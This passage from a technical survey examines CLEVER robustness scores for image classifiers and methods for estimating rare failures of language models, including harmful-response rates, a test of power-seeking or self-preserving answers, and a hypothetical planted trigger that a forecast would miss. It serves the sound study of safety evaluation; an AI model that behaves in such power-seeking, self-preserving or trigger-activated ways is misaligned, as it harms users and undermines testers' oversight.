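The attack distances are from the Carlini–Wagner attack. The average scores are all lower than these distances, by factors of 1.2 to 3.5, as estimates of a lower bound should be. The gap was wider in ℓ∞ distance, where the gradient-sign attack's distances were about 3 to 13 times the scores. The sampling radius may partly explain this. Weng and colleagues report R = 5 for all their experiments, but a pixel could change by at most 1, so almost all the points in an ℓ∞ ball of that radius are not images.

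Weng and colleagues suggest that a large gap between the score and the size of the perturbation an attack finds may mean that a stronger attack exists but hasn't been found. The gap may equally mean that the bound is loose, as it is for classifier A in the two-dimensional example.

They also conclude that CLEVER agrees with the attacks about which networks are more robust. The evidence for this is mixed. On CIFAR-10, both measures put the bounded ReLU network last, and both improved with distillation. On MNIST, however, the undefended seven-layer network ranked second out of four by attack distance and last by CLEVER. Adding bounded ReLU to it raised the score from 0.721 to 0.833 but lowered the attack distance from 1.500 to 1.337, so the claim that this defence worked on MNIST rests on CLEVER alone. For the ImageNet classifiers with random targets, the two rankings were exactly reversed:

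| Network | Carlini–Wagner distance | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 |

The attack distances are close together, so their order could easily be due to chance. But the scores differ by more than half, and the attack distances show no difference that large.

### How well the curve fitted

To check the choice of distribution, Weng and colleagues ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the fit for each image. The test measures the largest gap between the observed distribution of batch maxima and the fitted one, and a fit passed if its p-value was above 0.05. On the MNIST network with bounded ReLU, between 93.3% and 98.2% of images passed, depending on the norm and target class. On every other network, at least 98% passed, and often all did.

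These pass rates are weaker evidence of a good fit than they appear. A correctly calibrated test at this level rejects 5% of samples even when the distribution is exactly right. Here it often rejected none, probably because the curve had been fitted to the same maxima it was tested on, which makes the standard test too lenient. A good fit also doesn't confirm the endpoint, which lies beyond all the observed maxima, because two curves can fit those maxima equally well and have different endpoints.

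### Running time and number of batches

On one GTX 1080 Ti graphics processor, a batch of 1,024 points took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet, 5.0 for ResNet-50 and 8.9 for Inception-v3. With 500 batches, a targeted score therefore takes about 24, 42 and 74 minutes respectively.

Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough, since the ℓ2 scores hardly changed between 50 and 500. Using 50 batches cuts a ResNet-50 run to about four minutes. An untargeted ImageNet score would still take nearly three days per image if each of the 999 competing classes needed its own run, as in the published algorithm.

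For other networks, they recommend starting with a small number of batches and doubling it until the score stops changing. This is a sensible way to avoid wasted computation, but the score can stabilize without being accurate, because in high dimensions even a tenfold increase in samples may bring the largest observed gradient hardly any closer to the true maximum. In their tests, the number of batches clearly affected the score only for the MNIST network with bounded ReLU.

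### A second-order score

The first-order bound assumes that the margin could fall at its steepest possible rate all the way from x₀. In their follow-up paper, Weng and colleagues replace this assumption with the actual slope at x₀ and a limit on how quickly the slope can change. For a network that is smooth enough to have second derivatives,

g(x₀ + δ) = g(x₀) + ∇g(x₀) · δ + ½ δᵀH(x₀ + sδ)δ, for some s between 0 and 1

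where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the margin's curvature. Let B be the norm of the gradient at x₀, let A be the largest norm of the Hessian anywhere in the ball, and let r be the size of the perturbation. Then

g(x₀ + δ) ≥ g(x₀) − Br − ½Ar²

and the right-hand side stays positive until

r = ( −B + √(B² + 2A·g(x₀)) ) / A

The score is this distance, capped at R. Computing B takes a single gradient query. A is another unknown maximum, so the tester estimates it as before, by sampling the Hessian norm at random points and fitting a reverse Weibull distribution. In ℓ2, the Hessian norm is the greatest curvature in any direction. Power iteration can find it by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian, without writing out the whole matrix.

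Either score can be higher. In the invented cat example, the margin over dog is 3 and the first-order score is 0.25. If the slope at x₀ is 4, the second-order score is 0.47 when the largest curvature is 10, but only 0.21 when it is 100.

The method suits networks built from smooth units such as tanh or sigmoid. It does not work for ReLU networks, whose curvature is zero everywhere except at the kinks, where it is undefined. Weng and colleagues tested it on a seven-layer tanh network with 72.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, using 100 batches of 200 points for both scores:

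| Competing class | Carlini–Wagner distance | First-order score | Second-order score | Images with a higher second-order score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely | 0.310 | 0.057 | 0.051 | 46% |
| Random | 0.264 | 0.049 | 0.036 | 24% |
| Runner-up | 0.101 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 82% |

The second-order score did best against the runner-up class, which has the smallest margin, as the formula predicts. When the margin is small, curvature has little effect and the second-order distance approaches g(x₀)/B, while the first-order distance is still g(x₀)/L. The second-order score was higher on 82% of images, by an average of 58%. The average over all images rose only from 0.024 to 0.026, so most of the gains must have been on images with low scores.

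Using curvature did not close the gap to the attack distances, which were still about four to seven times larger than both scores. A tester could calculate both scores and keep the larger one, which would be a valid bound if L and A were exact. When L and A are estimated by sampling, that choice favours whichever score has been overestimated.

### Software and other ways to find the constant

Weng and colleagues published their own code for CLEVER, and the score is also available in an open-source Python library from IBM Research. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes this library, which works with TensorFlow, PyTorch and several other machine-learning frameworks. The function `clever_t` calculates the targeted score, and `clever_u` calculates the untargeted one. The library's description presents the score as a distance within which the class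 cannot change, but it also explains that the Lipschitz constant behind the score is an estimate, so a user who reads only the first part could mistake the score for a certificate.

Other methods calculate an upper bound on L instead of sampling. Dividing the margin by a number that is too large gives a distance that is too short but still safe, so these methods do produce certificates. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, review the main ones:

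- Fast-Lip works out which ReLU units are always on or always off throughout the ball and assumes the worst about the rest. This limits how large each coordinate of the gradient can be.
- LipSDP uses only the fact that an activation function's slope lies between two known limits, and solves an optimization problem called a semidefinite program to get a bound for the whole network.
- LipMIP finds the exact constant of a ReLU network in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms by turning the search into an integer program.

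Luo and colleagues describe CLEVER as scalable and often tight, but without formal certificates. They say LipSDP and LipMIP give much stronger guarantees but need considerably more computation. Finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, and under a standard assumption in complexity theory, even a good approximation cannot be computed efficiently in general. Luo's doctoral thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2025), gives the same assessment of CLEVER, but it incorporates the review, so it is not independent support.

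*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) presents a method for computing upper bounds with less computation. The method goes through a network one layer at a time. At each layer, it calculates which values the inputs in the ball can produce, uses them to narrow the possible slopes of the activation functions, and passes the result to the next layer.

CLEVER only estimates the local Lipschitz constant, but an estimate is easily mistaken for an upper bound. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) presents CLEVER as an example of work on tighter upper bounds for that constant.

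## How accurate CLEVER is where the true value is known

If an attack finds an adversarial example whose distance from the input is smaller than the CLEVER score, the score is too high. On small ReLU networks, a tester can also check CLEVER's estimate of the local Lipschitz constant against the exact value calculated by a solver.

### Scores beyond a known adversarial example

If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance r, the minimum adversarial distortion is at most r, so a CLEVER score above r is not a valid lower bound, regardless of how strong the attack was. Such a score must come from an estimate of L that is too low. The margin falls from g(x₀) to zero or below between x₀ and the example, so it must fall at a rate of at least g(x₀)/r somewhere, and L is at least that large. If the score is twice r, the true L is at least twice the estimate.

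Weng and colleagues counted such cases for 100 images on each of their ImageNet classifiers, using ℓ2 distances from the Carlini–Wagner attack:

| Network | Least likely class | Random class | Runner-up class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 25% | 23% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| MobileNet | 4% | 2% | 0% |

They point out that the attack distance was only slightly below the score in the Inception-v3 cases. But the nearest adversarial example may be closer than the one the attack found, so the true errors could be larger. Carlini and colleagues showed that even a strong attack can miss the nearest example. These percentages are therefore minimum failure rates, because they leave out scores that are above the distance to the nearest example but below the attack distance. For random and runner-up targets, Inception-v3 also had the highest average score of the three networks, perhaps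 partly because some of its scores were too high.

In ℓ∞, no score exceeded an attack distance, but the average scores were several times smaller than the distances, so an estimate of L could be far too low without raising the score above the attack distance. No score exceeded the gradient-sign attack's distance in ℓ2 either, because that attack is weak in ℓ2. Its average distances on these networks were mostly above 2, while the Carlini–Wagner attack's were below 1.

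On some of the smaller networks, even the average score was above the average attack distance, although this never happened in the untargeted tests:

| Network | Competing class | Average attack distance, ℓ2 | Average CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Least likely | 2.349 | 3.312 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Random | 1.923 | 2.565 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Runner-up | 1.404 | 1.583 |
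| MNIST, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 1.128 | 1.383 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 0.262 | 0.599 |

For at least one CIFAR-10 image, the true constant was more than twice the estimate, because some image must have a ratio as high as the ratio of the averages. The averages don't show how many images failed.

Capped units are a plausible explanation for the bounded ReLU results. A bounded ReLU unit has zero slope once its input passes the cap. Nearly all of CLEVER's samples lay at a distance of about 5 from the image, where many units may have reached their caps, so the sampled gradients would have been smaller than those near the image.

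The networks with one hidden layer used softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU, so kinks in the activation function cannot explain CLEVER's errors on them. On the CIFAR-10 network, the average score was about 0.6 for all three kinds of target, even though the runner-up class was by far the easiest target. The attack distance was 0.262 for the runner-up and 1.123 for the least likely class.

### Comparison with exact Lipschitz constants

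Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, compared CLEVER's estimates of L with exact values. Their solver, LipMIP, represents each ReLU unit's state as a 0-or-1 variable and uses linear inequalities to tie it to the unit's input. It writes backpropagation in the same form, since a unit passes the gradient on when its state is 1 and blocks it when its state is 0. An off-the-shelf optimizer then finds the largest gradient norm in the region.

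They trained 20 small networks to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Each had three hidden layers of 20 units, and they tested it on 20 randomly placed ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1. They also trained 20 networks on synthetic data with ten input numbers and tested those over the whole unit cube. CLEVER used its usual 512,000 gradients. The table gives the average error in L for several methods, and what an error of that size does to the distance g(x₀)/L:

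| Method | Error in L, MNIST | Resulting distance | Error in L, synthetic | Resulting distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 1,000 sampled gradients | −42% | 72% too long | −33% | 49% too long |
| CLEVER | −37% | 59% too long | +28% | 22% too short |
| LipLP | +39% | 28% too short | +362% | 78% too short |
| Fast-Lip | +63% | 39% too short | +388% | 80% too short |
| LipSDP | +114% | 53% too short | +39% | 28% too short |

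CLEVER divides by its estimate of L, so if that estimate is 0.63 times the true constant, the distance it computes is 1/0.63, or about 1.59, times what it should be.

On MNIST, CLEVER used 512 times as many samples as the plain maximum but came only five percentage points closer to the true value, so fitting a curve recovered very little of the shortfall. On the synthetic networks, CLEVER overestimated L by 28%. A sampled gradient can never be larger than L, so the entire overestimate came from extrapolating the curve. Because the errors go in both directions, a tester can't correct the score by multiplying it by a fixed safety factor.

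Jordan and Dimakis repeated the tests with the constants that apply to ℓ1 distance. CLEVER's estimates were 38% too low on MNIST at radius 0.1, 27% too low at radius 0.2, and 13% too low on untrained random networks with 16 inputs. For the synthetic networks, their table lists an error of zero for CLEVER and 4% for the exact method. Those two rows are probably swapped, which would make CLEVER's estimates 4% too high.

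The last three methods in the table always overestimate L, so their distances are too short but safe. LipLP is LipMIP with the 0-or-1 variables allowed to take any value in between. On the MNIST networks, it took about 0.2 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for CLEVER and 69 for the exact solver. Its error in L was about the same size as CLEVER's, but in the safe direction. CLEVER therefore has little advantage over either method on networks this small.

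*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), which introduced Fast-Lip, reports that the certified distances were within a factor of two or three of the exact minimum adversarial distortion on small networks. It also reports that the method ran on networks with more than 10,000 neurons.

### When an inflated score is still a valid bound

Underestimating L always lengthens the distance, but the result may still be shorter than the minimum adversarial distortion. The bound g(x₀)/L assumes that the margin falls at its steepest rate all the way, which is usually pessimistic. The uncapped score stays valid as long as the estimate L̂ satisfies

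L̂ ≥ g(x₀)/Δ_min

The right-hand side is the margin's average slope between the input and the nearest adversarial example, which can be much lower than the margin's steepest slope.

Classifier A in the two-dimensional example has a margin of 1 at x₀, a true constant of 50 and its nearest adversarial example at 0.10. Any estimate of 10 or more therefore gives a distance no greater than 0.10. An estimate 37% too low, 31.5, gives 0.032 instead of 0.020, which is still well below 0.10. For classifier B, any underestimate gives a distance that is too large, because the margin falls at the same rate everywhere. An estimate 37% too low would give 1.43, which the cap reduces to 1, still more than the true distance of 0.90. Sampling would not underestimate B's constant, however, because every sampled gradient equals it.

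So a score below the attack distance is weak evidence that CLEVER estimated L accurately, because the bound may have been conservative enough to offset the error in the estimate. The 37% error on MNIST also does not show how many scores would have been invalid, because Jordan and Dimakis measured the constants and not the distances to the nearest adversarial examples.

Errors in L also matter when someone uses CLEVER to compare networks. Jordan and Dimakis found that the absolute errors of the estimators they tested grew during training and with network width. A change in the score can therefore reflect a change in the error. When they computed the constants exactly, they found that a common form of ℓ2 weight regularization, which penalizes large weights, gave a higher Lipschitz constant than training without regularization.

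### Why no fast method can guarantee accuracy

Jordan and Dimakis also proved that the difficulty is not peculiar to CLEVER. Let m be the size of a ReLU network's description, which grows with the number of inputs and units. For distances in ℓ1 or ℓ∞, and for any constant c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of L within a factor of

m^(1−c)

The permitted error factor grows almost in proportion to the network's size. The theorem assumes the exponential time hypothesis, under which no algorithm can solve 3SAT, a standard logic problem, in less than exponential time. This hypothesis is unproven and stronger than the assumption that P ≠ NP.

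The proof turns a graph into a network. An independent set is a group of vertices with no edges between them, and even approximating the size of the largest one is extremely hard. The network has an input for each vertex and, in a later layer, a unit for each vertex. A vertex's unit switches on only when its own input is close to +1 or higher and all its neighbours' inputs are close to −1 or lower. The units of two neighbouring vertices can't both be on, so the vertices whose units are on form an independent set. Each unit that is on adds at most 1 to the gradient's ℓ1 norm, and for some input the norm equals the size of the largest independent set. This is the largest the norm can be, so a good estimate of the largest gradient norm would also be a good estimate of the size of the largest independent set.

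The theorem covers only deterministic algorithms, and CLEVER samples at random, but random sampling fails more directly on the same construction. If the graph has 40 vertices and a single largest independent set, and the inputs are drawn uniformly from a cube centred on zero, the gradient is largest only when all 40 inputs have the right sign. This happens in fewer than one in a trillion draws, so a run of 512,000 draws has less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding the largest gradient.

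This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may be easier. LipMIP takes exponential time in the worst case, but it solved the small MNIST networks in about a minute on average.

Later work shows that the problem remains hard in several special cases. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, studied networks with few inputs. Under the same hypothesis, they show that no algorithm can do much better than listing all the network's linear regions, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. They also show that an algorithm can compute the constant for ℓ1 distance in polynomial time if the network is convex, meaning that its output is a convex function of the input. For ℓ2 distance, however, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, prove that deciding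 whether the constant reaches a given threshold is NP-complete even for a convex network with one hidden layer.

Approximating the Lipschitz constant is hard even for deep networks that take a single number as input. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio below 22/21 for such networks, so none can guarantee accuracy to within about 4%.

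### Tests on very small networks

*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) compares CLEVER with lipDT, a method whose results are guaranteed even with rounding errors. lipDT divides the input region into boxes and calculates a guaranteed range for the gradient norm in each. It discards any box whose upper limit is below the highest lower limit found so far, splits the rest, and repeats. This gives an interval that must contain the true Lipschitz constant. Splitting a box with n inputs creates 2ⁿ new boxes, so the method is practical only up to about ten inputs unless it needs no splits.

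In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained networks with one input and one hidden layer to fit eleven data points. CLEVER was usually very accurate, with an average error of about −1%. But for a network with 3,000 hidden units, it gave a constant of about 127 at epoch 251 and values below 4 at all other epochs. The correct value at epoch 251 was 2.4456, so the estimate was about 52 times the correct value. They note that training is random and could have produced a real jump, so only the validated method could show that this one was false.

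The error at epoch 251 would make the safe distance far too short, which is less dangerous than making it too long. It also shows that the fit can make the estimate worse where plain sampling would probably have worked. A network with one input and 3,000 hidden units has at most 3,001 linear pieces, so a large sample could reach most of them, and the largest sampled gradient could not have exceeded 2.4456.

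Another test used a random network with two inputs and two hidden units, in a box of radius 10⁻⁷ around the point where both units switch. CLEVER's estimate was 12.7% too low. LipMIP and Fast-Lip, which are exact or safe in theory, were 87% too low because of rounding errors. A supposedly certified distance based on either would have been almost eight times too long.

The published weights show that the network has four linear regions in the box, with gradient norms of 0, 0.041, 0.282 and 0.323. The correct answer is 0.323, but CLEVER returned 0.282 and LipMIP returned 0.041. The steepest region fills about 1.4% of the box, so 512,000 accurately drawn points would include roughly 7,000 from it. CLEVER probably missed it because of single-precision arithmetic, in which numbers at these coordinates are about 5 × 10⁻⁷ apart, more than twice the width of the box. CLEVER's 12.7% error is therefore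 a warning about numerical precision and is little evidence for or against extreme value theory.

On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of ten units, CLEVER's estimate differed from the true value by less than a ten-thousandth of a percent. But this was an easy case. lipDT found the exact constant in a box of radius 0.001 without splitting it, which means that the gradient norm was practically the same throughout the box.

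Luo and colleagues describe CLEVER as often tight. That description fits the one-input networks well, apart from the outlier, but not the MNIST networks that Jordan and Dimakis tested.

### What the fitted curve cannot detect

Because the gradient norm of a ReLU network takes only finitely many values, the limit theorem does not strictly justify the reverse Weibull fit. For a network with one hidden layer of U units and d inputs, Weng and colleagues show that the number of values is at most

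M = Σ (from i = 0 to d) C(U, i)

With 20 units and an MNIST image, M is 2²⁰, or about a million, which is already twice the number of gradients CLEVER samples.

Let π be the share of the ball in which the gradient norm equals its largest value, L. A run of N draws finds that value with probability

1 − (1 − π)ᴺ

If the steepest region fills 1% of the ball, all 500 batches will almost certainly reach it and record the same maximum. That maximum is already the answer, and fitting a smooth curve to 500 identical numbers is a badly posed problem that can give an arbitrary endpoint. This may be what happened at epoch 251. If the region's share of the ball, π, is 10⁻⁶, a run of 512,000 draws finds it about 40% of the time. If π is 10⁻⁸, a run finds it only about 0.5% of the time, and otherwise the fit estimates L from gradients sampled elsewhere.

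A good fit to those gradients doesn't show that the sample included the steepest points. Two networks could be identical except in a region with π = 10⁻⁸, where the second is ten times steeper than anywhere in the first. In 99.5% of runs, the same random points would produce the same batch maxima for both networks, and therefore the same fitted curve, goodness-of-fit result and score, although the true constants differ by a factor of ten. Adding batches makes missing the region less likely, but no test on the sampled maxima can detect a miss.

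A region that sampling is likely to miss can still extend far from the image. For a CIFAR-10 image, the points within 99.4% of the sampling radius make up only 10⁻⁸ of the ball's volume. With the radius of 5 that Weng and colleagues used, there is about a 0.5% chance that any of 512,000 uniform draws falls within 4.97 of the image. Adversarial examples for such images can be only about 0.2 away.

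## Estimating rare failures of language models

A language model generates a response to a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Prompts have no natural perturbation ball, because changing one token can reverse a sentence's meaning, and two prompts with almost no words in common can mean the same thing. The tester therefore chooses a distribution over prompts, such as the questions users are likely to ask, instead of a noise distribution.

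The output is usually random too. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws the next token accordingly, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. Let r(x) be the probability that a response to prompt x shows the behaviour the tester is worried about. Over a distribution D of prompts, the failure probability is

q = E[ r(X) ], with X drawn from D

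Some researchers make the model's output deterministic and sample prompts at random. Others fix the prompt and estimate r(x). Others estimate r(x) for many prompts and forecast how high r(x) will get.

### Random prompts with fixed outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, always let the model pick its highest-scoring token, so the output M(x) depends only on the prompt. Their work comes from the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. For a chosen target token t, the task is to estimate

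P( M(X) = t ), with X drawn from D

Wu and Hilton used small language models with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The eight prompt distributions included hexadecimal strings, English words and Spanish text. Each prompt had 21 to 34 tokens, drawn independently. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts from each distribution. They then selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimator had a budget of about 65,536 model calls, too few for direct sampling to be useful.

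Two of their four methods use importance sampling, drawing prompts from a distribution that makes the target token more likely:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients to estimate how much each token raises the target's score at each position, and makes the helpful tokens more common. It still draws every position independently, so it cannot favour particular combinations.
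- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) favours whole prompts that give the target a high score. It moves between prompts by a random walk that replaces one token at a time.

The other two extrapolate from the model's internal activations and need no prompt that produces the target:

- Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and uses it to estimate how often the gap closes.
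- Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the model's last internal vector for 65,536 prompts and splits each vector into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder. Pairing every part with every remainder gives 2³² synthetic vectors, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target. This assumes that the two pieces are independent, although the method only ensures that they are uncorrelated.

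Wu and Hilton report squared errors in the logarithm of the probability. Converted into typical multiplicative errors, their averages are:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 13× | 14× | 14× |
| GLD | 11× | 12× | 12× |
| QLD | 7.1× | 9.2× | 9.3× |
| ITGIS | 4.4× | 6.0× | 7.5× |
| MHIS | 6.1× | 5.9× | 5.3× |

Importance sampling methods did best at every model size, and the ranking was the same under the main loss function. Among these methods, Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) did best on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in those models.

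A real tester would get worse results than Wu and Hilton did, because they adjusted each method's estimates before scoring with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't know. They did this partly to deal with estimates of zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without that adjustment. For the rarest tokens, the importance samplers often found no prompt that produced the token and returned zero. QLD's estimates were too high, and the error grew as the tokens became rarer.

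Parulekar and Liu also ran adaptive multilevel splitting on the internal vectors. This version had less bias than QLD, but its errors varied more from token to token. When underestimates and overestimates counted as about equally bad, it did better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly the same on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted as much worse, QLD did better because QLD's estimates were too high.

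Importance sampling can also fail because triggering prompts are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its prompt. Finding a prompt that produces a given hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of the probability of that output without finding one.

### Fixed prompts with random outputs

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained chat models. They compared 10,000 randomly sampled responses with the response a model gives when it always picks the most likely token. They used another model to judge which responses were harmful.

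| Model | Requests with a harmful top-token response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second column is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful response even if none had. The Olmo figure suggests that the error rate was well below that, at least for Olmo's responses, but judge errors could still account for some of the increase.

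Angell and colleagues avoid drawing so many responses by using importance sampling, in which they sample from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often. They report matching direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, their comparison leaves out requests for which none of 10,000 direct samples was harmful, so it barely tests the method at probabilities far below 10⁻⁴. Some of their reported estimates are much smaller, including one of 5.0 × 10⁻¹².

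Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested a similar method on rarer events. The method adjusts the weights of a copy of the model to make an event more common, while limiting how far the copy drifts from the original. They tested it on more than 300 events whose probabilities had been estimated independently, some as low as 10⁻⁹, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In the family of events that was easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for probabilities below 10⁻⁷, even counting the computation used to adjust the copy.

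For events this rare on the smaller model, estimates from 128 responses each had an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. This is accurate enough to distinguish a probability of 10⁻⁶ from one of 10⁻⁹, but not to compare two models with similar risks. Responses sampled from the altered copy can also miss some of the ways an event happens, as with any importance sampling.

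*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead makes random edits to whole responses and accepts or rejects each edit. When Yang and colleagues tested this approach on events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, it found no examples.

Splitting can work without an altered copy. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply it to partly written responses:

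1. Start N responses, each with a weight of 1/N, and let the model write the next stretch of each.
2. Group the partial responses by how likely they seem to end in the rare event, using signals from the model's internal activations.
3. Copy responses in sparse groups and drop some in crowded ones. Share each group's total weight equally among its members, so that the total does not change.
4. Repeat until the responses are complete, then add up the weights of those that show the event.

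Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial responses look risky. The method can continue 500 copies from the risky group, each with weight 0.00002, and 500 from the rest, each with weight 0.00198. A risky copy that ends in the event adds only 0.00002 to the estimate.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased no matter how the tester groups the responses. But as with ordinary splitting, most runs may produce estimates that are too low if the internal signals do not predict which responses will lead to the event.

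### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

Developers test far fewer prompts than users send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the tested prompts to forecast the highest risk among a much larger set of prompts. They call r(x) the elicitation probability of prompt x. Let Q(n) be the value of r(x) that only one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest value to expect among n prompts.

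The method gives each prompt a score,

ψ(x) = −ln( −ln r(x) )

and assumes that, for high enough scores, the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln P( ψ(X) > ψ ) = aψ + b, with a negative

Extreme value theory predicts this pattern if the maximum score approaches the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n gives a score of −(ln n + b)/a (their published formula has the sign of b reversed), which converts to

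−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−1/|a|), where C = exp(b/a)

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −ln Q by the same factor.

Here is an invented example that uses two points instead of ten. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities above 10⁻⁸, and the top 0.1% are above 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast applies that factor again at each step:

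| Number of prompts, n | Exponent | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (observed) | 8 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 (observed) | 6 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100,000 | 3.375 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000,000 | 2.53 | 2.9 × 10⁻³ |

In the formula, a is about −8.0 and b is about −27.9. The forecast is sensitive to the highest values in the test. If the top-0.1% value had been half as large, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 3.4 times lower, at 1.2 × 10⁻⁴.

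### Forecast errors

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. In most of these tests they measured the probability of one specific answer, which the model's token probabilities give without any sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the results for larger sets, and compared the tail fit with a normal curve fitted to all the scores. The average errors, in orders of magnitude, were:

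| Quantity | Tail fit | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one response per prompt | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average. The tail fit's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal curve.

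The forecasts were more accurate in a smaller test that sampled actual responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. The average error for the highest elicitation probability was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the highest value in the test would remain the highest gave an average error of a factor of about 3. Another experiment tested whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions. The average error was only 0.06 orders of magnitude, though this test was probably easier because many of the highest probabilities were already large.

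### Whether the unseen tail continues the seen one

All these extrapolations assume that the rarest cases follow the pattern of the less rare ones. Jones and colleagues found that the choice of pattern strongly affects the error. When they increased the test from 100 prompts to 1,000, the normal curve's error for the share of risky prompts rose from 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude, while the tail fit's error fell slightly. The extra data let them fit the normal curve more precisely, but it still had the wrong shape.

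Wu and Hilton saw something similar with QLD. More samples improved its accuracy, but it levelled off below that of importance sampling, which suggests that the independence assumption is the problem. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their method's worst underestimates to a mismatch between the fitted distribution and the real tail, and found little evidence that slow mixing was the cause. At the end of the tail, even the reference values are uncertain. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 2³² prompts, so its measured probability has a relative error of about 48%.

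The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability covered at most a 900-fold increase, from 100 prompts to 90,000. Tests of the overall chance of failure went up to 500,000 prompts, but they reused the same 100,000 prompts, so they contained no new rare ones. Liu and colleagues cite over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, which is over 2.5 million times as many as in a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues say that reaching this scale takes only slightly more extrapolation on a log-log plot, but the short distance on the plot is not evidence that the line stays straight.

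Extreme value theory doesn't guarantee a straight line here, since the distribution of the maximum score need not approach the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel family partly by analogy with how a language model's training loss falls as computation increases. Their formula also implies that, with enough prompts, at least one will produce any given behaviour almost every time. In the example above, Q(n) reaches 50% at about 2.5 × 10¹³ prompts. If a model's elicitation probability could never exceed some limit below 100%, the formula would eventually overestimate the risk.

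The dangerous error is an underestimate, as it is with the curve that RoMA fits to an image classifier's scores. Suppose that one prompt in a million makes the model misbehave every time, perhaps because of a planted trigger, and that all the others follow the example above. A test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly include no prompt of this kind. The forecast for a million prompts would still be about 0.3%, but there is a 63% chance that the million include at least one with an elicitation probability of 100%. A held-out set of 90,000 prompts would probably not reveal the mistake, because it has only a 9% chance of including such a prompt.

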